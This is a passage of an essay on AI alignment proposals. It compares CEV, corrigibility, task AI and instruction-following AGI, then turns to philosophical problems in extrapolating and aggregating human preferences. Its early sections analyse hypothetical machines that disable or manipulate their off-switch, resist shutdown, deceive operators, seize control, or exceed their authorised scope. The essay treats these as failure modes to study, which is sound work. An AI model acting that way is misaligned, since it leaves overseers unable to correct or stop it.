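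The last difference is what happens if the first attempt fails. Squashed strawberries would do little harm, and a team could begin with simpler jobs and work up to this one. But a machine able to build strawberries cell by cell might also be able to break into other computers, manipulate its operators or design something smarter than itself. If it did these things for purposes of its own, there might be nobody left to try again. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from not getting a second attempt. He says that with a hundred years and unlimited attempts people would find out which ideas worked, and he doesn't claim that the problem is impossible in principle.

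How much the first attempt matters depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of arguments about sudden improvement, expects abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers could learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing to the training of the next. The commenter concedes that the argument might fail if AIs began to improve themselves without human involvement. Another reply correctly noted that the absence of a sudden jump so far does not rule one out. Gradual improvement would still give developers more chances to find mistakes while they were harmless, and it would help most with machines that people can still correct.

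### Why Yudkowsky rejects both kinds of machine

*AGI Ruin* presents CEV and corrigibility as two approaches to building a safe superintelligence, and argues that both are unworkable, for different reasons.

CEV depends on giving the machine exactly the right goal. Yudkowsky objects that human values, or even a procedure for finding them, are too complicated to teach on the first attempt. He thinks that programmers can't write them out by hand, and that the training data, the learning method and the thing to be learned are also out of reach at that stage, because CEV is "too weird and complicated".

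A corrigible machine would not want exactly what we want, but would let us stop it. Yudkowsky considers this less hopeless than CEV, though "still lethally unworkable". Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, and so to resist being stopped. As he puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and the same applies to a task as limited as duplicating a strawberry.

Suppose that the strawberry machine scores 1 if it finishes the job and 0 if somebody switches it off first, and that there is a 5% chance that somebody will. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch, its score is 1, so it will disable the switch. The designers might try to prevent this by awarding it a score of *b* for being switched off. It can then choose among

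leaving the switch alone: 0.95 + 0.05*b*

disabling the switch: 1

making somebody press it: *b*

The machine still does best by disabling the switch if *b* is less than 1, and by frightening somebody into pressing it if *b* is more than 1. If *b* is exactly 1, the three options are equally good, and the machine has no reason to mention that the switch has broken. Researchers at MIRI looked for a formula that would make a machine accept being shut down without trying to cause the shutdown, but did not find one.

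Yudkowsky expects training to run into the same difficulty. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, and then training it to treat 222 + 222 as 555. The system might give this answer on problems like those in its training. But once it was good enough to solve very different problems, its general understanding of arithmetic would probably override the exception. He thinks accepting shutdown would be a similar exception for a machine that is good at achieving goals.

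He warns that people can convince themselves the problem is easy by switching between the two approaches. They may respond to the objection that human values are too complicated to teach by saying that the machine only has to obey, and to the objection that obedience is unstable by saying that a machine with good values would not resist us. The first reply relies on the obedience that teaching values was supposed to make unnecessary, and the second relies on the good values that obedience was supposed to make unnecessary.

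The case against corrigibility is the weaker of his two arguments. One institute's failure to find a formula is some evidence that the formula is hard to find, but it does not prove that none exists. The calculation about the switch also assumes that the machine cares only about outcomes. As Byrnes argued, a machine could care about people staying in control along the way, which would give it a reason to leave the switch alone. Nobody has shown how to train such a concern reliably, so the argument is still a good reason not to assume that a limited task makes a machine docile.

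His standard for success is very low. He would accept a powerful AI that completed some vital job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. When he calls the problem too hard, he means he does not expect us to achieve even this.

### Why Arbital leaves CEV to a second AI

Arbital gives several reasons for not attempting CEV first. A machine running it would be autonomous, with all the difficulties of autonomy. CEV is also an odd goal because the procedure refers to itself, and phrases such as "know more" are too vague to program directly.

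Arbital tentatively proposes resolving CEV's vagueness by building the machine in three layers. The first is a system that learns goals from people. People use this system to build the second layer, in which they teach the machine to do what they know they mean. In the third, they tell the machine in ordinary words to carry out CEV, and rely on it to understand what they mean by "know more".

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes how a machine might understand its orders better. Suppose people tell it to cure a patient's cancer. If it has a general notion of human health, it will plan to seal the blood vessels it cuts, because people usually prefer plans that leave patients healthy. If it also has a model of what its users believe, it can warn them when it expects a result they don't. "Do what I know I mean" is more demanding still and requires an explicit model of human psychology.

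A strawberry machine could work with much less. If it didn't know whether the leaves should match too, it could ask. The machine that runs CEV needs all three layers, and an error in a lower one can ruin everything above it. As an invented example, if each layer had a 90% chance of being right and the chances were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Careful testing might improve the odds a good deal, but the tested layers are certain to last only until the machine first rewrites itself, when it might replace them.

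According to Arbital, it is wiser to begin with a task AI if advanced AI is twenty years away or less. The task AI would perform a "pivotal act", a relatively simple job that removes the immediate danger, for example by preventing others from building an AI that kills everyone. Soares similarly recommends giving the first machines simple, limited goals, then handing the future over to a process that can reliably work out what to aim for.

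CEV could still be useful long before anyone builds it. People who disagree about what the future should contain could agree now that a later project should attempt CEV, and could set up checks to hold the project to it. Agreement might be easier while nobody knows what CEV's answer will be. The arrangement would work only if whoever controls the first machine is willing to let the second one go ahead.

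Even if researchers leave CEV until later, Yudkowsky advises them to think about autonomous AIs first and list everything that could go wrong, then check which of those problems a task AI would avoid. He fears that people who start with the task AI will miss some of the problems.

### A machine that follows instructions

Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes a different way to postpone the hard questions. The machine's only lasting motive would be to follow instructions from the person in charge of it, as that person intended. It would check with that person before doing anything of consequence.

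Herd takes a good employee as the model. When asked for a report, this employee repeats back what they will write and when they will finish it. When told to sell more of one product, they don't take customers from another of the company's products. Even if they are certain that their boss longs for a holiday, they don't cancel a month of the boss's appointments without asking. Similarly, a machine told to make two strawberries would say which plant it meant to copy and what materials it needed, then wait for approval.

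This differs from CEV because the machine only has to learn what people mean by their words, not what they would want after long reflection. Herd thinks that we are nowhere near knowing what an autonomous AI should do in the far future, but that some near-term improvements are fairly obvious. People could order those improvements while they thought about the rest.

The proposal also gives people a way to repair mistakes. They could order the machine to tell the truth, ask how it would interpret various commands, and redesign it if they disliked the answers. If it followed instructions even roughly, it could help them make it follow instructions better. Herd estimates that language models already understand what people mean more than 90% of the time, and thinks diligent questioning might make up for the rest. That depends on which misunderstandings remain, since a single one about whether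 the operators should survive would matter more than several about the date of a meeting.

Herd discusses several ways the plan could fail. The machine might kill its user straight after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. It might take over the world to make sure that it could carry out any future command. Unless it cares about future commands, it has no reason to accept a change of plan, but caring about them also gives it a reason to resist being shut down, which is a new form of the corrigibility problem.

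Herd's answer is to ask the machine the right questions while it is still too weak to control anyone. The plan requires AI to take months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Herd accepts that these risks could rule the plan out if that took days. Questioning would also fail if the machine had been deceptive from the start. Developers might also replace part of a well-behaved machine with something more powerful, without knowing whether the new part would behave equally well.

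Another difficulty would remain even if the machine were perfectly willing. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that it would be hard to give sensible instructions to something far more intelligent than ourselves. The strawberry task largely avoids this problem because we know what a strawberry is and can tell when we have two. An instruction to "make people healthier" runs into it because a superintelligence might have thousands of ways to do that, involving changes to our bodies that no patient or doctor has ever thought about, and the instruction would not specify which to choose. The machine could ask us, but we might not understand the question.

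### Whether a useful task is a safe one

A limited task may still require dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky thinks the useful ones always do, because the first project to build a very powerful AI must use it to stop less careful projects from building another soon afterwards. His example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He does not advocate this, and chose it because it slightly overstates the power required. He argues that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do anything comparable.

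He also does not think that developers can give an AI only the abilities the job needs. An AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. By the same reasoning, an AI that can assemble a strawberry from molecules could probably assemble a virus. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its design keeps working.

Supporters of limited tasks can accept this and still try to restrict how the machine uses its abilities. *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics* quotes his principle that designers should choose the plan requiring the least dangerous thinking from the machine. The machine might normally look for solutions in one field at a time, so that a search across every field would be rare and visible to the programmers. While making strawberries, it could think freely about cell walls, but any thoughts about the security guard's debts would stand out. Programmers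 would need a reliable way to tell what it was thinking about, which *AGI Ruin* says they lack.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that so much ability must belong to one agent with one goal. He describes general intelligence as a collection of AI services, each with a bounded job. One service might map the strawberry's cells while others designed the tools and checked the results, and none would need the overall task as its goal. This would reduce the danger if the services stayed separate, but would help less if developers joined them into a single agent, as Herd expects them to do because agents are more useful.

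In an exchange below Arbital's entry on task AI, Christiano doubts that waiting for actual orders adds much safety. He considers a safe task AI altered to consult its user only occasionally and otherwise predict what the user would say. He argues that the altered AI should cause a catastrophe only if it predicts wrongly or if the original AI would have caused one anyway. Most wrong predictions would be harmless, and an AI does not need a complete theory of human value to predict that users will not order their own deaths. An AI that had to ask instead of predicting would soon be impractical, because people would need help from other AIs to make its long-term decisions, and those AIs would need decisions from people too.

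The other commenter objects that Christiano has assumed a solution to the hardest part of the problem, which is designing a machine that could kill someone only if it made a wrong prediction. A machine that searches for plans its user would approve might correctly predict that the user will approve a plan, but the user's approval could be a mistake and the plan could kill them. Christiano replies that a safe design should not search for plans in that way. So they disagree about whether such a machine can be built, and neither presents a complete design.

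The same commenter thinks it more likely than not that an autonomous AI would be much harder to build safely than a task AI that reports back. But they allow that almost all the difficulty could be in getting a machine to do anything at all that its designers specify, in which case going from the strawberry task to CEV might add only 1% to the difficulty.

The strawberry task may also be harder than it needs to be. About two people die every second, and an AI that cared about them would not want to make two strawberries and then stand idle. An AI that followed the instruction would need enough drive to master cell biology but no interest in anything that happened afterwards, which is a strange combination to train. Developers might find it easier to make an AI that cares about people in some ordinary way, but ordinary concern for people has no stopping point, so this approach would lose much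 of the task's appeal.

### Who gives the orders

An obedient AI leaves power with whoever commands it. Someone who can tell it to make two strawberries can also tell it to make a weapon. Arbital calls this moral hazard. The builders of an autonomous AI are tempted to misuse their power mainly during development, before they have much more of it than anyone else, while the users of a task AI face that temptation every time they give an order.

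This is an advantage of CEV, though it depends on the builders resisting temptation once. They would have to include everyone's wishes rather than only their own, and then give up control. If they failed, an autonomous machine would carry out their selfish goal even if they later changed their minds.

Herd accepts that following instructions makes the problem of power worse, and thinks the most likely outcome is that we solve the technical problem but fail politically. If people believe they can control a superintelligence, governments will race to build one, perhaps with espionage and violence. Herd would not want to be the person in charge of one, since that person would be an obvious target, and notes that vicious people seem to have been over-represented among past leaders. If many people had such machines, one reckless owner might be enough to cause a disaster.

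The hopeful reply is that a ruler with an honest superintelligence could ask it for advice. It might explain how to avoid a war or how to stop dangerous AI projects by fairly gentle means, and Herd expects leaders to think harder as the danger becomes obvious. Good advice would help a ruler who was well-meaning but confused, but it would be of little use to everyone else if the ruler asked how to stay in power.

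### Knowing human values and pursuing them

Language models have made one part of the problem, specifying human values, look easier. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people, and that this should reassure those who had expected this part to be very hard. He thought designers might now have a usable way to tell a machine which outcomes are good, which they had long lacked, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

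Soares had rejected a similar argument the year before. He imagines a company that trains an AI to answer moral questions correctly and to let certain characters remove it from video games, and then concludes that alignment was easy. The AI later becomes much more capable. It still knows the right answers, but it starts to resist being shut down and to deceive people when that is useful. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people who understand this still use contraception.

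The analogy with evolution supports the distinction between knowing a goal and having it, but it is weaker evidence of how often a system will know a goal without having it. Evolution could not foresee the problem or adjust its methods, and Soares agrees that people have a better chance because they can. He also admits that we probably already have most of the evidence for his view that we will get in time, so people it has not convinced may stay unconvinced until it is too late.

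In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The report suggests that keeping a capable system to the job it was given is already hard in practice, though it does not show whether a superintelligence would resist correction.

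Barnett's argument and Soares's reply are compatible, because a model may describe human values well while the same machine, or another one, pursues something else. Even if designers made a machine pursue that description, the description might fail under strong optimisation, for the same reasons that any proxy might. The strawberry task would require the model to recognise a bad side effect, whereas CEV would require it to judge futures unlike anything people have written about, and nobody could check its answers.

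If Barnett is right, however, the strawberry machine loses some of its advantage, because giving designers less to specify helps less when specification is easy. The case for the limited task would then rest more on people being able to check and correct the machine. People could supervise the making of two strawberries from beginning to end, but not the work of a machine settling a galaxy several billion light years away. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* suggests that different assumptions about the amount of human supervision may also explain part of the dispute over whether good behaviour will survive as AIs become more capable.

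## Whether one person's extrapolated wishes have a definite content

To find out what billions of people would agree on, a machine first has to work out, at least roughly, what each of them would want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) calls this task "Personal CEV". Philosophers have tried since at least the nineteenth century to say what a better-informed person would want, and CEV may face the same difficulties they did.

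### The ideal adviser

Several philosophers judge what is good for a person by asking what a fully informed version of her would advise her to want. Connie Rosati named these "Ideal Advisor" theories. The advisor is fully informed because a person's actual wants can rest on false beliefs. If Nadia wants to drink from a glass that she believes contains water, but it contains bleach, getting what she wants would harm her. The theories ask what the advisor would recommend, rather than what she would want for herself, because the two can differ. If Nadia wants to see a film, it is good for her to look up the times, but a fully informed Nadia already knows them and has no wish to look them up.

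In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. John Rawls and Richard Brandt later defended related views. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, which is close to CEV, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning.

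These philosophers were defining what is good for a person. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that CEV has the more practical purpose of helping a machine estimate what is good for people accurately enough to produce a decent place to live. Unlike a definition, which has to be right in every case, an estimate can be useful despite some errors. This defence is useful, but not every supporter of CEV can rely on it fully. Arbital also defends a theory of ethics that matches CEV, on which a person who asks "What is right?" is asking what an idealised version of themselves would want. If that theory is correct, the idealised wishes are the only thing the estimate can be accurate about, so it matters whether they are definite.

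### Comparing lives by living them

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson present his main argument roughly as follows.

1. Some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them.
2. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
3. So an adviser who is to compare the lives must live each one without remembering the others, and recover all the memories at the end.
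4. Someone who remembers every life may see them too differently from the people who lived them to judge them properly.
5. So there may be no single self who can compare the lives.

Suppose Nadia could become a nun or a touring musician. The nun would come to find applause empty, and the musician would come to find the convent dull. An adviser who lived both lives and then recovered both sets of memories would remember the convent while knowing what applause is like, which the nun never knew. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser mad. We could require that the adviser be sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Nadia would stay sane.

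He also objects that there are too many advisers. Nadia's outlook at thirty differs from her outlook at sixty, so improved versions of her from those two ages may give conflicting advice, and picking one would be arbitrary.

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, an idea from Bostrom. The machine would simulate many Nadias, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and appoint some of them to vote and trade with one another. No member would have to live more than one life, so none would need amnesia, and their disagreements would end in a decision. But no member could compare her own life with all the others. The choice of members would also matter, since a parliament picked at random would be mostly mad if most of Nadia's possible lives drove her mad. A reader asked why voting should be acceptable within one person when we do not accept it as the final way to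 compare the well-being of different people. The question matters because the same Nadias could reach a different decision under a different voting rule.

In a comment below *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questions whether the best judge of a life is the person who has lived it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he does not want his volition to treat that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would have the adviser predict his future experiences and judge them by his current values, including his current concern for his future selves. This works well for heroin but is harder to apply to the convent, because Nadia's future devotion might look like an addiction to the musician and like wisdom to the nun. Yudkowsky admits that he has mostly moved Sobel's problem into the task of working out a volition.

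Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to a perfect existence might see Nadia's life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson are not sure that the parliament avoids this problem. Yudkowsky traces the problem to the way people feel losses, typically 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. The adviser sees Nadia's life as a loss because it measures her life against its own. But valuing things by gains and losses leads people to contradict themselves, so the machine would have to replace that method with consistent scores for outcomes anyway. The adviser would then see that Nadia could gain a great deal from modest improvements. This answer seems good enough, if the machine can find such scores.

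### Why Nadia should listen

Nadia might understand the advice perfectly and still not care about it. Norlin (1995) explains this in a review of Rosati's work. Suppose Nadia freely tells her friends their faults and lacks the empathy to notice that this hurts them. The adviser must be able to feel what the friends feel to understand Nadia's options fully, and so might tell her to stop. Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Without empathy, Nadia may be no more moved by the adviser than someone who hates chocolate would be by an imaginary self who loves it.

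According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, philosophers base a person's good on her desires because the standards for judging her life should not be completely alien to her own aims. An adviser whose feelings are quite different from hers seems to bring alien standards back, which undermines the theory's reason for starting from her desires.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity might have to be so changeable that they had no personality that could prefer either. Norlin replies that she shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to advisers who know everything about the options, and that she might accept an adviser who knows everything the actual person could know.

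If Norlin is right about that, Rosati's objections count more heavily against Arbital's version of CEV, in which people know everything the AI knows, than against the 2004 paper, which cautions against relying on wishes that nobody could explain to the person now. However, limiting what an adviser knows also leads to more mistakes.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to another of Rosati's complaints, that these theories identify a person with her current motives and so cannot deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts personal ideals among those motives. CEV does much the same by including what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. This gives Nadia a reason to listen if she already wishes she were kinder, but not if she is content as she is.

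The philosopher David Enoch asks why we should improve Nadia's judgement at all. We change the battery in a watch because there is a correct time, and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, if Nadia's wishes make things good for her, it is not obvious why we should replace her actual wishes with improved ones. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, part of an exchange with Sobel, Enoch again observes that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of people's actual responses.

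One reply is that wishes are about things in the world. Nadia wanted water, so someone who takes away the bleach she mistook for it serves a wish she already has. That justifies correcting her factual mistakes, but it does much less to justify making her more patient or removing a hatred that involves no factual mistake. A moral realist can reply instead that there are moral facts for better judgement to get right, but would still need evidence that these particular improvements bring people closer to them.

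### Choosing the improvements

Even if Nadia agrees to defer to an improved self, someone has to choose the improvements. Suppose that nearly everyone who spends a year on a silent retreat comes back without ambition, and that Nadia, who is ambitious, would too. Today she says the silence would only wear her down, but afterwards she would say it had let her see clearly. The retreat would teach her nothing false. The machine cannot determine whether to include it by asking what she would want "if she knew more", since what a year of silence is like is one more thing she could know.

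The designers could, without consulting Nadia, give every extrapolated self complete information. This would produce wishes she could never understand, and it might not settle her conflicts. If knowing a great deal about a situation does not tell her how to weigh honesty against kindness, it is unclear why knowing everything would.

Alternatively, the machine could follow Nadia's own opinions about how she ought to reflect. But these opinions may conflict or be mistaken. For example, she might prefer methods that protect her favourite beliefs from criticism. It also isn't obvious why these opinions should overrule the rest of her wishes. CEV puts Fred's wish to be free of hatred above his wish to kill Steve, and most of us are glad of it, but Fred has both wishes.

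If the improved Nadia is to choose the method, the machine first needs a method for improving her. CEV's instruction to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated" has this circularity. Requiring that the improved person approve of the method used does not help much, because the Nadia who came back from the retreat would recommend retreats, and a thoroughly brainwashed Nadia would approve of brainwashing.

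These problems would matter little if all sensible methods led to nearly the same wishes. Some disagreement would also be tolerable if some wishes were still clear, just as some men are certainly bald even though people can't say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. Or one might say that Nadia has to decide what to become, and that no prediction can do this for her. That is an attractive view of how to live, but a machine following it could only wait for her to decide.

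### The same two arguments in opposite orders

Extrapolated people are supposed to consider all the arguments, but they have to consider them in some order. Suppose we score Nadia from 0 to 100 on how far she thinks strangers should count equally with her family and friends, and she starts at 50.

The first argument is that a stranger's pain hurts as much as her brother's. It raises her score by 20, but only if she already has some sympathy for its conclusion, meaning a score of at least 40. The second argument is that a person who never favours anybody has no real friends. It lowers her score by 20, but only if she is not too committed to strangers, meaning a score of at most 60.

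| Argument she hears first | Start | After one argument | After both | After hearing both many more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's pain hurts as much | 50 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Friendship requires favouritism | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Whichever argument Nadia hears first persuades her, and the other can then no longer change her mind. Two versions of Nadia who hear the arguments in different orders therefore reach different decisions, with one giving her savings to strangers and the other giving them to her brother. Both have the same information and have heard the same arguments, and neither will change her mind however often she hears them again.

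An ideal reasoner weighing independent pieces of evidence about a fact would reach the same conclusion in any order. If one piece multiplies the odds by 4 and another halves them, even odds become 2 to 1 whichever comes first. But the order of Nadia's arguments can affect her conclusion, because each argument changes what she cares about and so how she receives the next. To say that one order had led her astray, we would need some standard for what she should have concluded, and her extrapolated wishes were supposed to provide that standard.

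The machine could try both orders, find that the results differ, and leave the question open. It would be harder to know what to do if 90% of the possible orders led to the same conclusion, because that percentage depends on which orders the designers include and how likely they consider each one.

Nadia is invented, so her case shows only that such a thing is possible. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites survey research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values. Such effects might well disappear after a thousand years of reflection, but nobody has observed a person reflect for that long.

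### Separating what Nadia wants from how she acts

In his comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes how a machine might extrapolate a person's wishes in practice. It builds a model that accurately predicts her decisions and separates her ultimate values from her beliefs. It then replaces those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again. Predicting that Nadia will drink the bleach is straightforward in principle, but the rest of the procedure depends on whether the machine can separate her values from everything else that affects her behaviour.

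Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a machine cannot do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a goal *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner" *p*, which turns a goal into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and blunders. If *π* is what the person would do in every possible situation, a reading of the person is any pair for which

*p(R) = π*.

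They assume that the machine already knows *π* completely, so watching the person for longer would not help.

Suppose Nadia puts a spoonful from the sugar bowl in her tea every morning, even on the day somebody has filled the bowl with salt. We would say that she wants sweet tea and made a mistake. At least three simpler interpretations predict the same behaviour.

| Reading | Her goal | How she chooses | How a machine should help |
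|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Whatever she does scores 1 and everything else scores 0 | She picks the highest score | Leave her alone, even with the salt |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Whatever she does scores −1 and everything else scores 0 | She picks the lowest score | Stop her from doing anything she does |
| Indifferent | Everything scores 0 | She behaves this way whatever her goal is | Anything will do |

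Any goal fits her behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. A machine that cannot rule out any goal also cannot limit the harm it might do, because whatever policy it follows, there is some goal by which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when many fit the same data, does not help us choose between readings of Nadia. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Any reading of Nadia contains enough information to work out her behaviour, by applying the planner to the goal. A few extra lines turn a program for her behaviour into a program for any of the three readings in the table. So the programs for all three are almost as short as the program for the simplest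 possible reading.

The reading we want is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of Nadia's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Suppose, for illustration, that a program for her behaviour needs 1,000,000 bits, each reading in the table needs 1,000,100, and the reading we want needs 1,050,000. If each extra bit halves a reading's probability, as is usual in this approach, the reading we want is 2⁴⁹⁹⁰⁰ times less probable than each of the others.

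The claim that the sensible reading is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people's judgements of rationality contain much detail that cannot be inferred from behaviour. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choice is rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

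Another result, which doesn't depend on this conjecture, is that every reading has a mirror image, with the goal *−R* and a planner that pursues the opposite of any goal it is given. If the sensible reading is that Nadia likes sweet tea and is fairly good at getting it, the mirror image is that she hates sweet tea and is fairly good at getting what she hates. The two make identical predictions and differ in length by only a few instructions, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

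To choose the sensible reading, the machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. One common assumption is that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. That rules out the anti-rational Nadia. But if the real Nadia misses every deadline because she always underestimates how long her work will take, the machine may conclude that she likes missing deadlines. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions, combined with enough data, will suffice. Other assumptions might be that people usually mean it when they say they regret something, or that they usually succeed at easy tasks.

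People evidently share many assumptions of this kind, since nobody who watched Nadia grimace at her tea would think she had wanted salt. The theorem therefore shows that the designers, or the examples they choose, have to supply part of the standard for finding her wishes, not that she has no definite wishes.

A defender of CEV can reply that the machine would study Nadia's mind as well as her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has judged from the cards that she will win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that she will lose. These goals are opposites, but we could tell which one she has if we could see whether she reasoned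 from the cards or from his behaviour.

This makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it. Nothing in a brain is labelled "estimate of winning" or "desire for money", so someone has to decide which activity counts as a belief and which as a wish. Neuroscience might make some of those decisions much less arbitrary than others.

The same formalism describes a machine that drugs someone. If a drug makes Fred delighted with an empty box, his behaviour could mean that he now wants empty boxes or that the drug has stopped him from pursuing the diamond. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest calling the drugging an override if his new behaviour serves his original goal very badly. They also note the unwelcome consequence that, if Fred is often irrational, a machine built only to achieve his goal does better by taking control away from him.

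### When a wish depends on a false picture of the world

Replacing beliefs with better ones works well in the bleach case because Nadia and the machine both have a concept of water. Other wishes are harder to carry over. Suppose Nadia visits her mother's grave every Sunday so that her mother won't be lonely, and the machine knows that the dead feel nothing. In its picture of the world, her mother has no loneliness to relieve. Nadia's wish might become a wish to honour her mother's memory, to keep lonely living people company, or to continue a comforting habit, or it might disappear. The new fact rules out the old wish but doesn't determine what, if anything, should replace it.

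The machine could predict how Nadia would react to learning the truth, but she might react differently if a priest told her the week after the funeral than if she read it in a textbook ten years later. Fred still wished to be free of hatred after he stopped believing in celestial beings, but not every wish leaves such a clear goal once the belief behind it is gone.

A superintelligence might understand the world so differently from us that many of our wishes would be like this one. For instance, most people want to survive, and think of themselves as a single self that continues from day to day. If that belief were mistaken, it would be unclear whether they should want a computer to copy their minds, and the answer would greatly affect how many people a galaxy could support.

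### Preferences that go round in a circle

Nadia might also contradict herself without being wrong about anything. In Arbital's example, somebody prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A utility function would have to satisfy

*U*(onions) > *U*(pineapple) > *U*(mushrooms) > *U*(onions),

which is impossible, because onions would have to score higher than themselves. If Nadia would pay 10p for each swap she prefers, she could trade onions for mushrooms, mushrooms for pineapple, and pineapple for onions, and have the slice she started with and 30p less. Experimenters find real preferences of this kind, for example by arranging three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

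Arbital replies that we can still help her. We could offer all three toppings at once and see which she picks, or find out which she enjoys most. We could let her choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Or we could work out what she would ask for after somebody explained that her preferences were circular, and fall back on one of the other answers if this depended too much on the explanation. It would be much less helpful to refuse to deal with her, or to give her pepperoni because it would taste best to her, even though she is a vegetarian.

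This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a person with inconsistent wishes has no wishes worth serving. But the suggestions can conflict. Nadia might pick onions from the three even if she would enjoy mushrooms most. Neither would harm her, so we hardly need to decide which she really wants. If her circular preferences were instead among three futures for a galaxy, and the machine had to act before the galaxy went out of reach, we would need to decide.

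### What counts as a reasonable extrapolation

CEV's defenders can accept much of this, because the machine does not have to act on every result. Suppose the designers extrapolate Nadia by ten methods, and all ten show that she does not want to drink bleach or be turned into paperclips, but they give different results about strangers and her brother. The machine could then protect her from bleach and paperclips and leave her to decide about her savings. According to Arbital, if a method shows no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being turned into paperclips, the designers have probably picked a "silly" way to interpret them. If every reasonable-sounding method failed, we would need some other idea of what it means to help.

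Whether this works depends on which methods count as reasonable. For example, the anti-rational reading, in which Nadia wants everything she avoids, has to be excluded because otherwise the methods would agree on almost nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can easily write down what makes a reading reasonable, and say that doing so would probably solve the problem of finding people's goals.

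The designers could instead test each method on easy cases. Each method should yield the answers that Fred wants the box with the diamond and that Nadia did not want salt. People from very different cultures would probably agree on these answers. The tests use our present judgement as the standard, but that is sensible where hardly anyone disagrees, and we have no other place to start. They would rule out the anti-rational reading at once.

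It is much less certain that these tests would eliminate enough of the other methods. Two methods could agree about the diamond and the salt but disagree about the silent retreat. If the designers then reject one because they dislike its answer, they are relying on their own values in a case where extrapolation was supposed to correct them. If they keep every method that passes and require them all to agree, the machine will have less to act on. Suppose each method independently has a 90% chance of confirming some wish of Nadia's. Two methods would both confirm it 81% of the time, but twenty would all do so only 12% of the time. Real methods would be less independent, and the designers could require only most of them to agree, but then they would have to choose how many are enough.

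"Reasonable" therefore seems clear enough to support a machine that keeps Nadia alive, tells her about the bleach and otherwise leaves her alone, but not to determine what she would want done with a lifeless galaxy. Her answer might depend on whether she had been on the retreat, which argument she heard first, and what she had come to think a person is. Reasonable methods of extrapolating her wishes could differ on all three.

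## Whose wishes count and how they are combined

Even if the designers settle on a method for extrapolating Nadia's wishes, and it gives definite results for everybody else too, the machine still has to turn billions of sets of wishes into one plan for the galaxy. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides this problem into three questions: whose views the machine includes (who has "standing"), how it measures those views, and how it combines them.

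Baum argues that designers have to answer all three questions before they switch the machine on. The machine could hold a vote on who should have a vote, but somebody must first decide who takes part in it. In the United States, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. So designers who defer to humanity to avoid making ethical decisions will still have to make several.

### Who has standing

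CEV starts from the people alive when the machine begins its work, and they can extend membership to others. In Yudkowsky's example, the majority's extrapolated volition would decide whether to make chimpanzees citizens the next time the machine revised its procedure. Leaving chimpanzees out at first does little harm if people who knew more would want to include them. But if the programmers mistakenly included them at the outset, the chimpanzees' own wishes would help decide whether they stayed.

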